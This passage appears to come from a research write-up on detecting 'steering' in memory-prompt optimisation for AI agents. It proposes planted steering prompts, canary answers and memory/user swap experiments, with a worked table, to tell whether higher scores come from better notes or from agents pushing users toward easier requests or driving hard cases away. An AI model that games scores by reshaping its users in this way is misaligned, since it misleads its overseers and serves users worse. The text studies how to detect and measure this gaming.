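A developer could estimate p by generating proposals without selecting among them. If none of 1,000 proposals contained a steering strategy, p would be below 0.3% at 95% confidence. Comparing proposals generated with and without access to transcripts would also show how much that access changes p.

The developer would have to test the proposed prompts as well as read them. At the false-alarm rate suggested by the *PrefPO* results, a judge would flag about 128 of every 1,000 harmless prompts. If the base rate of steering were 1 in 1,000, only one flag in about 130 would be correct. Running the flagged prompts with simulated users would show whether the mix of requests changed. The developer would also have to test a random sample of unflagged prompts, because effective steering may not look suspicious.

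To measure the score advantage, the developer could write a steering prompt known to work and plant it among ordinary candidates. If repeated searches of 200 prompts each select the planted one about a quarter of the time, steering has roughly the advantage assumed in the example. Planting weaker versions, or only one part of the strategy, would show whether partial steering also survives selection. The developer could also send the planted prompt to reviewers without telling them, to see how often they catch it.

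Wahi describes a related check called a canary, a test case whose official answer is deliberately wrong. An agent that gives that answer has probably seen the answer key. Unlike a planted steering prompt, which tests what the selection process rewards, a canary detects a leak in the evaluation.

The most informative test would separate the effect of an agent's notes from the agent's effect on users. After several sessions, a developer could save each candidate's memory and the state of its simulated users. The developer could then test the candidate with its own memory but with the users returned to their original state, and again with the users as they are but with the memory produced by the starting prompt. Unlike context swapping during a search, this method would let each candidate keep its useful notes until the final test.

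In the accounts assistant example, better notes raised the score from 70 to 80 by improving success on hard requests, while steering notes raised it by the same amount by attracting easier requests. The table shows the next session's score for the same two prompts under each arrangement.

| Memory prompt | Own memory, own users | Own memory, original users | Starting memory, own users |
|---|---|---|---|
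| Better notes | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| Steering notes | 80 | 70 | 80 |

A gain from better notes moves with the memory when it is swapped, while the users keep any gain from steering. The developer should score only the first session after the swap, because steering notes might soon start to change the original users again. Some prompts would probably show both effects, and the size of each drop would indicate how much each effect contributes.

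A company can't return real users to their original state, but it could randomly assign them to different memory prompts for several weeks, then move everyone to the same agent and memory prompt, with an empty memory. If one group still brought easier requests than the others, its earlier prompt had probably changed what those users ask for. The company would also need to count the users who had left, since a prompt can raise its average rating by driving away people with difficult requests.
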